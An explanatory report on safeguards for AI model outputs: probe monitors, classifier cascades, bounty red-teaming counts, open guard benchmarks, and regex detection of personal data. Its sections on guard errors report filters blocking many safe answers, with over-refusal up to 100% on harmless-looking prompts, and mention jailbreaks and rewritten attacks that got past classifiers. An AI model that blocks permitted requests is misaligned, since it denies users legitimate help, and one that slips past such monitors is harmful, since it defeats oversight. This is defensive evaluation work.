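Finer labels may work better than a more sophisticated loss function. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. They then trained otherwise identical probes on either chunk labels or a single label per session. They measured accuracy at low false positive rates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one matched pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests and 0.863 at identifying harmful assistance, while the session-trained probe scored 0.641 and 0.614. The session-trained probe was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained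 any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. Both probes were trained with a version of the weighted loss, so weighting alone did not enable a probe to locate harm within sessions that were typically about 19,000 tokens long.

Even with chunk labels, an alert may come late. At the 5% setting, the final version of the monitor raised its first alert within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful sessions, and before that chunk in 279. It raised its first alert in a later chunk in 795 sessions and raised none in 168. In some of these cases, a system that delivers text as the model writes it could have released harmful material before any alert.

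### Cascades

A cascade checks every response with a classifier that needs little compute, and only the suspicious ones with a classifier that needs more. The first classifier does not refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the first cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, both stages were exchange classifiers built from language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the larger second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade used an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce its compute.

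The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe as the first stage. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. With a probe that costs almost nothing, the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

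If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier −5, the combined logit is −0.6, or a probability of about 0.35. The classifier can therefore override a false alarm from the probe. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would pass on about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, or fewer than one in a hundred of those passed on. An exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the classifier, so the classifier cannot correct the probe's misses.

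The researchers combined the scores because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the two agreed less on how to rank exchanges by harmfulness than two external classifiers did. Adding the probe to the Haiku 4.5 classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while adding a smaller external classifier helped only modestly. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for this test, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

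Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, attributes the difference to information inside the model that an external classifier can't get from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained monitors to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction planted in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original computations, and others used computations from running the same model on a paraphrased or reformatted transcript.

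The original computations helped in every setting, but they raised AUROC (the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. So anyone who could run the same model on the text again could get most of the useful information. These monitors were more complex than linear probes and were not meant to detect weapons information, so the result may not carry over to Anthropic's system. Still, the probe and the classifier may differ mainly because they rely on different models, as the members of any good ensemble do. Either way, the probe has the benefit of needing little computation.

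Google's version of the cascade has two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. In a separate cost comparison, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash could outperform that model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide in both cases.

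### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues tested each stage of the redesign by paying people to attack it. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. The table gives compute relative to the older system of separate input and output classifiers.

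| System | Relative compute | Refusals of production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

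The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The final system uses less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The cascade design accounts for only part of the reduction. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade, but an updated classifier alone gave a threefold reduction.

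The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. In its summary, Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38-point increase reported for the 2025 system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than either of the two before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of "shadow" operation, in which the classifiers scored real traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

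An average false-positive rate over all traffic can also hide frequent false positives for the few users who ask about biology or chemistry, since most conversations involve neither. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. It kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

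### How far to trust the vulnerability counts

The ranking of the four systems is based on 21 vulnerabilities. The oldest system had 13 in 695,000 queries, and the newest had one in about 198,000. If the two were equally vulnerable, we would expect the newest to have about three of those 14, but it would still have one or none about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled, because together they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries. If they were really as vulnerable as the oldest, a split this favourable to them would occur about 4% of the time.

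Both calculations treat queries as independent, but one participant may send thousands while developing a single attack, so the true uncertainty is larger. The results for the time needed to find an attack are also mixed. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find in the two-stage cascade, and the only one found in the final system took 30.

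The tests also differed in ways that affect the comparison. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. It also gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. But participants no longer had to spend credits on queries. If they sent more queries for each idea they tried, the rate per thousand queries would fall even if the classifiers were no better.

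The protected models also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4 and then Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the improvement may come from safety training. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is small for the exchange classifier, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check responses, so its advantage may come partly from its size as well as from seeing the prompt.

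No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but a footnote in the paper reports that outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The figure of five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries therefore reflects only what one group found under one set of incentives. Similarly, testers of the final system found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, but a better-equipped group might.

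All the counts come from Anthropic's tests of its own product and concern weapons of mass destruction. Much of the forbidden material in that field rarely comes up in everyday conversation. Cybersecurity is harder, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Google's chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. The Google researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

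Alfano and colleagues report better results in the same field. They replayed successful attacks on Beam and found that their monitor would have reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. In their main test, it caught at least 93% of harmful chunks, compared with 73% for a prompted language model, Kimi K3, at the same calibration target. But at low false positive rates, language models were better than the monitor at judging isolated requests. The replayed attacks came from an automated attacker that had received no feedback from the monitor, and the monitor missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

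Attackers still find ways past deployed classifiers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. The classifier reportedly blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has added after the reply. The system appends a short instruction to each conversation, and Claude reports whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with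 a false positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can't stop that response, but it helps Anthropic find misuse and improve its other classifiers.

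## How often do content classifiers get it wrong?

Anyone can download an open guard model and test it on responses with known labels. In recent comparisons, the best of the well-known families score about 84 out of 100 and the weakest about 60. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The Jev filter has a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 90.5% on XSTest, which gives an F1 of 89.4%. If half the responses in a test are unsafe, even a useless filter that flags every response gets an F1 of 66.7%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%.

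Researchers often test a content classifier on several benchmarks and report macro F1, which here means the average of its F1 scores across those benchmarks. Each benchmark counts equally, so a gain in F1 on a test of 400 responses raises macro F1 as much as the same gain on a test of 6,000.

### Open guards on responses

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on newly generated responses. They drew 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public collections and gave them to two safety-trained models and to versions of both edited to suppress refusals. They kept 5,000 exchanges. Three other language models labelled the responses by vote, marking 45% as unsafe.

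The table compares four of the main families on these responses and on six older English benchmarks. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham (2026) took the scores on the older benchmarks from a report by Qwen3Guard's developers.

| Guard model | Developer | F1 on new responses | Macro F1 on six older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Alibaba | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Nemotron guard, 8B | NVIDIA | 80.8 | 78.1 |
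| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Meta | 62.9 | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | Google | 57.9 | 62.3 |

The guards rank in the same order in both columns, which makes Qwen3Guard's lead more credible. NVIDIA has released several guards of this size, so its two figures may come from different versions. On the new responses, a guard that flagged everything would have scored about 62, close to Llama Guard 4 and above ShieldGemma. Those two guards are still more useful than that comparison suggests, because F1 doesn't count the safe responses a guard correctly lets through.

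Most guards did better on prompts than on responses. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 88.4 on prompts and the Nemotron guard's was 86.0, so a developer who picks an output filter by its prompt scores will overestimate how well it works on responses. The guards were also poor at quoting the passage that justified their verdict. On responses, even the best guard's quotations scored under 14% on a measure of word overlap with the reference passages. Such a guard can help a system block a response, but it can't reliably show which part to redact.

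Neither comparison includes IBM's Granite Guardian family. IBM reports that its models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with Granite Guardian 3.1 8B in first place. The GuardBench leaderboard covers prompts in several languages and more than 33,000 English conversations with responses to judge. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested later versions, but only on prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B classified 81.0% of them correctly, against 85.3% for Qwen3Guard 8B, but the smaller Granite Guardian 3.2 5B classified only 55.5% correctly, so accuracy can differ widely between versions in the same family.

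Rankings can also depend on whose benchmark is used. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) found in *GLiNER Guard* that an NVIDIA Nemotron guard beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard by 85.4 to 77.5 on responses from Aegis 2.0, which uses NVIDIA's own harm categories. On PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, the Nemotron guard lost by 64.4 to 74.8.

### HaloGuard 2.0 and the prompt shortcut

Lenin and colleagues designed HaloGuard 2.0 to stop a response partway through. The model has 0.8 billion parameters and uses the prompt as context. After each token of the response, it calculates the probability that the text so far is unsafe. It raises an alarm if that probability is at least 0.975 after any one token or at least 0.70 after two tokens in a row.

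Cunningham and colleagues had one label per exchange and adjusted their loss function to compensate. Lenin and colleagues instead labelled every token. For each unsafe response, they marked the onset, which is the point where it turns harmful. If a response opens with 40 tokens of refusal and then explains how to make a weapon, those 40 tokens are labelled "safe" and all later ones "unsafe". Training gives extra weight to tokens within 16 places of a change in label.

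The first training phase used 478,532 responses, about 30% of them unsafe, organised by a constitution of 46 policies. The resulting guard had a macro F1 of 72.8 on six English benchmarks, but it had learned to classify responses from the prompt alone. It could do well in training this way because almost 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from their first token.

The researchers confirmed this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one, a mistake that a guard with poor judgment would sometimes make. It typically first flagged the harmful responses 40 tokens before the harm began.

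For the second phase, the researchers created 106,043 corrective responses. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words, and about half of the unsafe responses begin harmlessly. The same model writes both, so the guard can't tell them apart by style. In an earlier attempt, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

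The researchers trained a copy of the guard further on the corrective responses. The copy learned to judge the response but scored lower than the original on the benchmarks, so they averaged the two models' weights and released the merged model. Macro F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell 38%, from 1,465 to 912.

| Benchmark | Responses | F1 after phase 1 | F1 of released guard | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
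|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 91.6 | 96.4 | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 72.3 | 83.0 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| XSTest responses | 446 | 68.0 | 85.4 | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 74.1 | 83.5 | 27.0% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 58.9 | 71.9 | 4.9% | 30.1% |

The last two columns describe the released guard. Across all 12,347 responses, it flagged 14.3% of the safe ones and missed 19.5% of the unsafe ones. Its macro F1 matches that of Qwen3Guard's 4B and 8B versions, which are at least five times as large and classify a response only after it is finished. But it missed nearly a third of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest, slightly more than before the second phase.

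The improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar data. Lenin and colleagues tuned the alarm thresholds on the benchmarks, but this mattered little. When they chose thresholds on half the data and tested on the other half, macro F1 was 83.3. A more serious problem is that they designed the corrective responses partly around the first guard's errors on the same six benchmarks. Although they kept the benchmark texts out of the training data, the corrections still target weaknesses found on those benchmarks.

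Averaging also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged guard had a recall of 47.6% on responses that turn harmful partway through, while the corrective model alone reached 72.6%. Although the corrective model's macro F1 was almost five points lower, a developer who most wants to catch harm early might still prefer it.

### Blocking a model that would have answered safely

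HaloGuard's first version sometimes flagged a safe answer because of the prompt it answered. A filter that checks only prompts can't avoid this mistake. *Safe responses matter* measures how often it happens and presents a remedy, OutGuard, which takes a majority vote among classifiers on a model's layers.

Each OutGuard classifier receives the activations for all the tokens of an output, but only one label for the whole output. It learns how much weight to give each token and classifies the weighted sum, so a short harmful passage can determine the classification. The labels come from a vote among five language models and depend only on the output, so a refusal or a warning counts as safe even when the prompt was harmful.

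The researchers tested OutGuard on models that accept images as well as text. The table shows results for one of them, LLaVA 1.6.

| Filter | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| QGuard | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| HiddenDetector | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| LoD, retrained on output labels | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% |

QGuard blocked everything and still had an F1 of 66.7%. The first three filters judge the risk of the input, so these labels put them at a disadvantage. If one of them blocks a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway, the test counts the block as an error.

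Retraining LoD on OutGuard's labels removed most of its wrongful blocks. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training a filter to predict harmful outputs, and a smaller part comes from OutGuard's design. ProGuard also examines the output, but it blocked 65% of safe outputs in the same test, so examining the output is not enough by itself.

OutGuard did worse on unfamiliar material. On two datasets it was not trained on, it blocked 21% of safe outputs from LLaVA and 26% from Qwen 3.5. On XSTest's safe prompts, which only look dangerous, its over-refusal rate was 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5. The other filters had even higher rates, between 71% and 100%, so all of them would frustrate users who ask such questions.

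### Errors by language

Lenin and colleagues also trained a multilingual HaloGuard on about a million responses in 17 languages. They tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, which contains the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so subject matter can't explain differences in its results between languages.

| Language or group | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% |
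| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% |

In Hindi, the guard flagged nearly three times as many safe responses as in English and missed nearly five times as many unsafe ones. A separate threshold for Hindi would not fix both problems, because lowering one error rate would raise the other. The true error rates may be higher in every language, because the researchers again used the guard's failures on this benchmark to create corrective training data.

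In tests by Wu and colleagues, 17 of the 18 guards, all but Llama Guard 4, had a higher F1 on Chinese responses than on English ones. Qwen3Guard 8B, for example, scored 88.0 on Chinese and 82.1 on English. However, they sampled the prompts in each language separately, so the English set may have been harder.

An average for a whole language can also hide differences among its speakers. A miss rate of 4.6% for English could combine a lower rate for standard written English with a much higher one for a regional dialect. To measure the rate for its own users, a company would need labelled examples of how they write. HaloGuard may also be less reliable on messages that mix languages, because every record in its training data is in a single language.

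### Disputed labels

A classifier's measured error rate depends on how the benchmark was labelled. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and judged about two-thirds to be real mistakes by the classifier. They thought the benchmark's label was wrong in 19.4% of cases and that the benchmark followed a different policy from theirs in 18.1%, with some cases counted in two categories. The reviewers were checking their own product against their own constitution, so another team might have excused fewer errors.

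For *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labelled 1,000 items from scratch, and three language models judged the same items using a written guide to the kinds and severity of harm. On responses, the best of the three agreed with the human labels 63.2% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 52.8% of the time. Many of the disagreements were probably small, because the best model's severity scores ranked responses in much the same order as the human ratings. But a disagreement between neighbouring levels still matters if the line between "safe" and "unsafe" falls between them.

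The finished benchmarks rarely show such disputes. When two annotators disagreed on a label in Ding and colleagues' own benchmark, a senior annotator chose the final one. *Shieldstral* (2026), a report on a 3-billion-parameter guard model, describes removing training examples when a language model disagreed with their labels. Zhang, He and colleagues removed test cases from *SafePyramid* (2026) that human reviewers found ambiguous. These steps make the labels more consistent, but they also remove borderline cases, where a deployed filter is especially likely to make mistakes.

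### The same response under another policy

Companies also disagree about what to forbid, so a guard can have a low error rate under one policy and a high one under another. To measure this, Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, in which half the responses are benign and the rest are divided equally among low, moderate, high and extreme severity. A strict policy permits only the benign responses, a moderate policy also permits those of low severity, and a loose policy forbids only those of high and extreme severity.

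Suppose a guard flags exactly the high and extreme responses, whichever policy applies. Its F1 is 100% under the loose policy. It falls to 80% under the moderate policy, where the guard misses a third of the forbidden responses, and to 66.7% under the strict policy, where it misses half of them and does no better than flagging everything.

Adjusting the threshold helps only to a limited extent. Ding and colleagues tuned Qwen3Guard's threshold separately for each policy, but its F1 on responses was still only 69.2 under the strict policy, compared with 81.2 under the moderate one and 79.5 under the loose one. WildGuard, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 66.7 under the strict policy and 54.5 under the moderate one. It would get the same scores by flagging every response, so tuning had apparently made it useless. Ding and colleagues' own guard, trained to rate severity from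 0 to 100, scored between 75.8 and 82.7 with tuned thresholds.

Policies can differ in what they cover as well as in how strict they are. Under HaloGuard's constitution, a rude response counts as safe if it gives no help with anything harmful. A school that installed HaloGuard to block insults could therefore still receive them, even with the classifier working as designed.

Even two scores under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. WildGuard's F1 on SafeRLHF responses is 92.7 in Ding and colleagues' results and 64.2 in the table compiled by Lenin and colleagues. A gap that large for the same guard must come mostly from differences in the test data, the labels or the set-up.

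Some newer guards let the developer supply a policy in words. This works well for simple questions, such as whether a text describes physical violence. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3 for its own guard and 94.1 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B on categories defined separately from the Shieldstral guard's training categories. Full policies are much harder. Zhang and colleagues gave models conversations with policies of about 16 to 33 rules and asked them to list every rule the conversation broke. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

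| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Rules in an invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This test is demanding because a typical conversation broke about six rules, and one mistake made the whole list wrong. A filter that only blocks responses needs to find just one broken rule. Still, the results support asking a guard about one rule at a time, along with any relevant exceptions, even though this takes more computation.

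### What a proof can cover

Tests reveal errors only on the examples they include. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prove that a classifier would flag every point in a region of harmful content. They defined this region in the classifier's last layer of activations, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. They could not define it in the text itself, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

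The final step of such a classifier has the same form as a linear probe, σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of activations. The researchers drew a box around the activations of known harmful texts, so that each activation xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Because σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box comes from the lowest possible sum:

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢ lᵢ, wᵢ uᵢ) + b

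If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, suppose two activations have weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first activation lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, then z_min = 2 − 1 = 1 and the lowest score is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the proof succeeds. If the second activation can reach 4, z_min is −2, the lowest score is 0.12, and the proof fails.

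Kezins and colleagues applied the method to three toxicity classifiers they trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 harmful texts to draw the boxes. The proof failed for every classifier, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. It failed even for the Llama classifier, which had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test.

A failed proof does not necessarily mean a harmful text can get through, since some points in a box may correspond to no text. But the researchers found that all three classifiers gave very low scores to some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes. Any box that contains such a text is bound to fail, so ordinary misses may explain part of the result.

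The researchers also gave a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted a statistical distribution to the harmful activations and calculated that the classifiers would flag 90% of it for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts, up from 6.

The method covers only the final step of the classifier, not the much larger network that turns text into activations. Kezins and colleagues tested it only for toxicity, and not on any of the guard models that companies use. Even a successful proof would not apply to harmful texts whose activations fall outside the box. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts that the researchers had held back for testing.

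## What can regular expressions find, and what do they miss?

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of character strings. A program searches a text for the pattern and returns every match. An output filter uses regexes to search text the model has already written, though developers can also use them to restrict what a model generates. A regex needs no training or threshold, and it always gives the same result on the same text. Regexes work well for finding identifiers with a fixed format, such as card numbers and email addresses, but badly for finding names.

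### A pattern for Social Security numbers

A US Social Security number (SSN) has nine digits, which people usually write in groups of three, two and four. The simplest pattern for one is:

`[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{4}`

Here `[0-9]` matches any single digit, the number in braces is how many digits must appear in a row, and each hyphen matches only a hyphen. The pattern finds the number in "Her SSN is 078-05-1120". It also flags 900-14-2207, the part number of a pump seal, because it has the same format.

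That false alarm is easy to remove. According to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, the agency never assigns a number that begins with 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, has 00 in the middle, or ends in 0000. A recipe from the technical publisher O'Reilly builds these rules into the pattern. Adapted for searching ordinary text, it becomes:

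`\b(?!000|666)[0-8][0-9]{2}-(?!00)[0-9]{2}-(?!0000)[0-9]{4}\b`

The parts that begin with `(?!` make the match fail if the digits inside them come next, but they match no characters themselves. `[0-8]` rules out a first digit of 9. The `\b` at each end stops the pattern from matching part of a longer run of digits. O'Reilly's original instead anchors the pattern to the start and end of the whole string, which is right for checking a form field but would miss a number in the middle of a sentence.

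The stricter pattern rejects 900-14-2207 but still flags a seal numbered 219-09-9999. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, about 889 million (898 × 99 × 9,999) satisfy all the rules, so the pattern rejects only about one in nine random lookalikes.

Both patterns also miss a genuine SSN written without hyphens, as in 078 05 1120 or 078051120. Replacing each hyphen with `[- ]?`, which matches a hyphen, a space or nothing, would catch both forms, but the pattern would then also flag most nine-digit order numbers. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, a list of what the company's open-source detector can find, describes US passport numbers as nine digits long and US bank account numbers as 8 to 17. Nightfall, which sells leak-detection software, estimates that over 90% of nine-digit numbers are false alarms, but it gives no method and has a commercial interest in the answer.

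Validity rules can also go out of date. A Cisco technical note on a mail filter describes a check that the first three digits of an SSN are below 800. Since June 2011, however, the Social Security Administration has assigned numbers at random, including from ranges it did not use before. Cisco's check would now reject a valid SSN that begins with 850.

### Adding a checksum

A checksum is a calculation that tests whether a number's digits are consistent with one another. Payment cards use the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

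In 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 14. The other eight 1s stay as they are. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

One random 16-digit string in ten passes the Luhn test, because for any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of 10. Suppose the retailer's assistant mentions 5,000 parcels a day, each with a random 16-digit tracking number. A pattern for 16 digits would flag all of them as cards. Adding the Luhn test would reduce the false alarms to about 500 a day, which is still too many to block. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger checksum, based on division by 97, which only about one random string in 97 passes.

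A checksum can also cause a miss. If a model copies a card number with one wrong digit, the number fails the Luhn test and the filter lets it through, although the other fifteen digits are correct. Some identifiers, such as SSNs, have no checksum, according to Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)*, so a filter has to look for further evidence in the surrounding text.

### Adding nearby words

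Microsoft's *Example 6*, a tutorial for Presidio, uses a pattern for US ZIP codes to show how context words raise a match's score. The pattern has a score of only 0.01 because any five digits can match. In the sentence "My zip code is 90210", the word "zip" raises the score to 0.4. By default, Presidio adds 0.35 for a context word and then raises any total below 0.4 to 0.4. A developer can also supply the context separately, for example from the heading of a database column.

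Microsoft's data-protection product Purview detects a Social Security number (SSN) only if a keyword such as "SSN" or "Soc Sec" appears within 300 characters of it. If the number fits the rules from before 2011, Purview assigns high confidence when it has dashes or spaces and medium confidence when it is nine plain digits. If the number fits only the newer rules, Purview assigns low confidence in either format. A company that acts only on medium confidence or above would therefore miss some numbers issued since 2011, including those of many children.

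The keyword requirement reduces false alarms, but it causes misses when a number has no label. M.Hath (2025), in *Purview confidence levels with SSN*, asked on Microsoft's support forum why a medium-confidence policy had let through most of a set of test numbers, including 123-45-6789. A moderator replied that the policy needed a keyword near the number, and suggested the low-confidence setting, saying it might match on the pattern alone. But Microsoft's definition of that setting also requires a keyword.

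A chatbot's reply may well lack a keyword such as "SSN". If a customer asks for the SSN on her file and the assistant answers "It is 078-05-1120", the keyword appears only in the question, so a filter would have to read the prompt as well to find it.

### Names, and numbers that belong to nobody

Names are harder to match than email addresses because they have no fixed markers like the @ sign and domain. A pattern for two capitalised words in a row would match "Greta Fontaine", but it would also match "Shift Supervisor" and most company names, and it would miss "greta" in a casual message. A list of all known names would not solve the problem, because new names appear all the time and many existing ones, such as Rose, Grant and May, are also ordinary words. A pattern can find a particular name that the developer supplies in advance, but it can't reliably find names that were not supplied.

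A regex also cannot establish whose number it has found, or whether the number belongs to anyone. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth* describes the case of 078-05-1120. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample Social Security card in each of its wallets, printed with the real number of an executive's secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher. Many buyers used the number as their own. In 1943, 5,755 people were using it, and over the years more than 40,000 reported it as theirs. The agency voided the number and gave Whitcher a new one, but 078-05-1120 still matches the stricter pattern.

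A regular expression for Social Security numbers also matches 219-09-9999, a made-up number that the Social Security Board printed on the cover of a pamphlet in 1940. Likewise, 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes the Luhn test, but it is a dummy card number that software developers use to test payment systems. Blocking these numbers protects nobody, though it does little harm. Blocking a shop's help line would do more harm, so a retailer's filter has to compare each phone number with the retailer's records.

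### Two experiments

Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, tested regex on the text sent with payments over x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for web resources. Each payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, any of which may contain personal data. Stantchev generated 2,000 synthetic sets of these fields, containing 875 labelled personal items, and compared patterns alone with Presidio's combination of patterns and a named-entity recognition (NER) model, which is trained to label names in text. A detection counted if it overlapped any part of a labelled item.

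| Item | Number in test | Recall, regex | Recall, regex and NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 321 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Email addresses | 313 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IBANs | 96 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SSNs | 85 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Phone numbers | 32 | 0.781 | 0.969 |
| Card numbers | 28 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All items | 875 | 0.625 | 0.834 |

The perfect scores depend on how Stantchev built the test. The generator drew each item from a small pool of values and wrote it in a few set formats, with SSNs and IBANs in their standard forms. Phone number formats varied more, and regex missed seven of 32, mainly numbers without separators such as +14155550182. Regex raised no false alarms, but the study does not describe adding deliberate lookalikes such as part numbers, so the result is little evidence of how regex would handle them.

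The result for names is more general, because a regex matches patterns of characters and names follow no fixed pattern. The NER model found 177 of the 321 names and wrongly flagged 21 other pieces of text. It did best with full names in ordinary sentences. Many names in the test were parts of web addresses, such as "john-smith", with no capital letters or surrounding sentence.

In November 2026, four employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup published *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which tested four designs for removing personal data from résumés. They generated 100 short résumés for warehouse jobs, each with nine personal items to remove (900 in all) and six business terms to keep. One design used only patterns and a rule that searches for the applicant's own name, which the system already knows. The other three added a trained model to find other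 people's names.

| Design | Items caught | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Regex and known name | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Fast hybrid (NER model for names, regex for the rest) | 100% | 13.48 ms |
| Hybrid (Presidio for names, regex for the rest) | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Presidio with a few added patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms |

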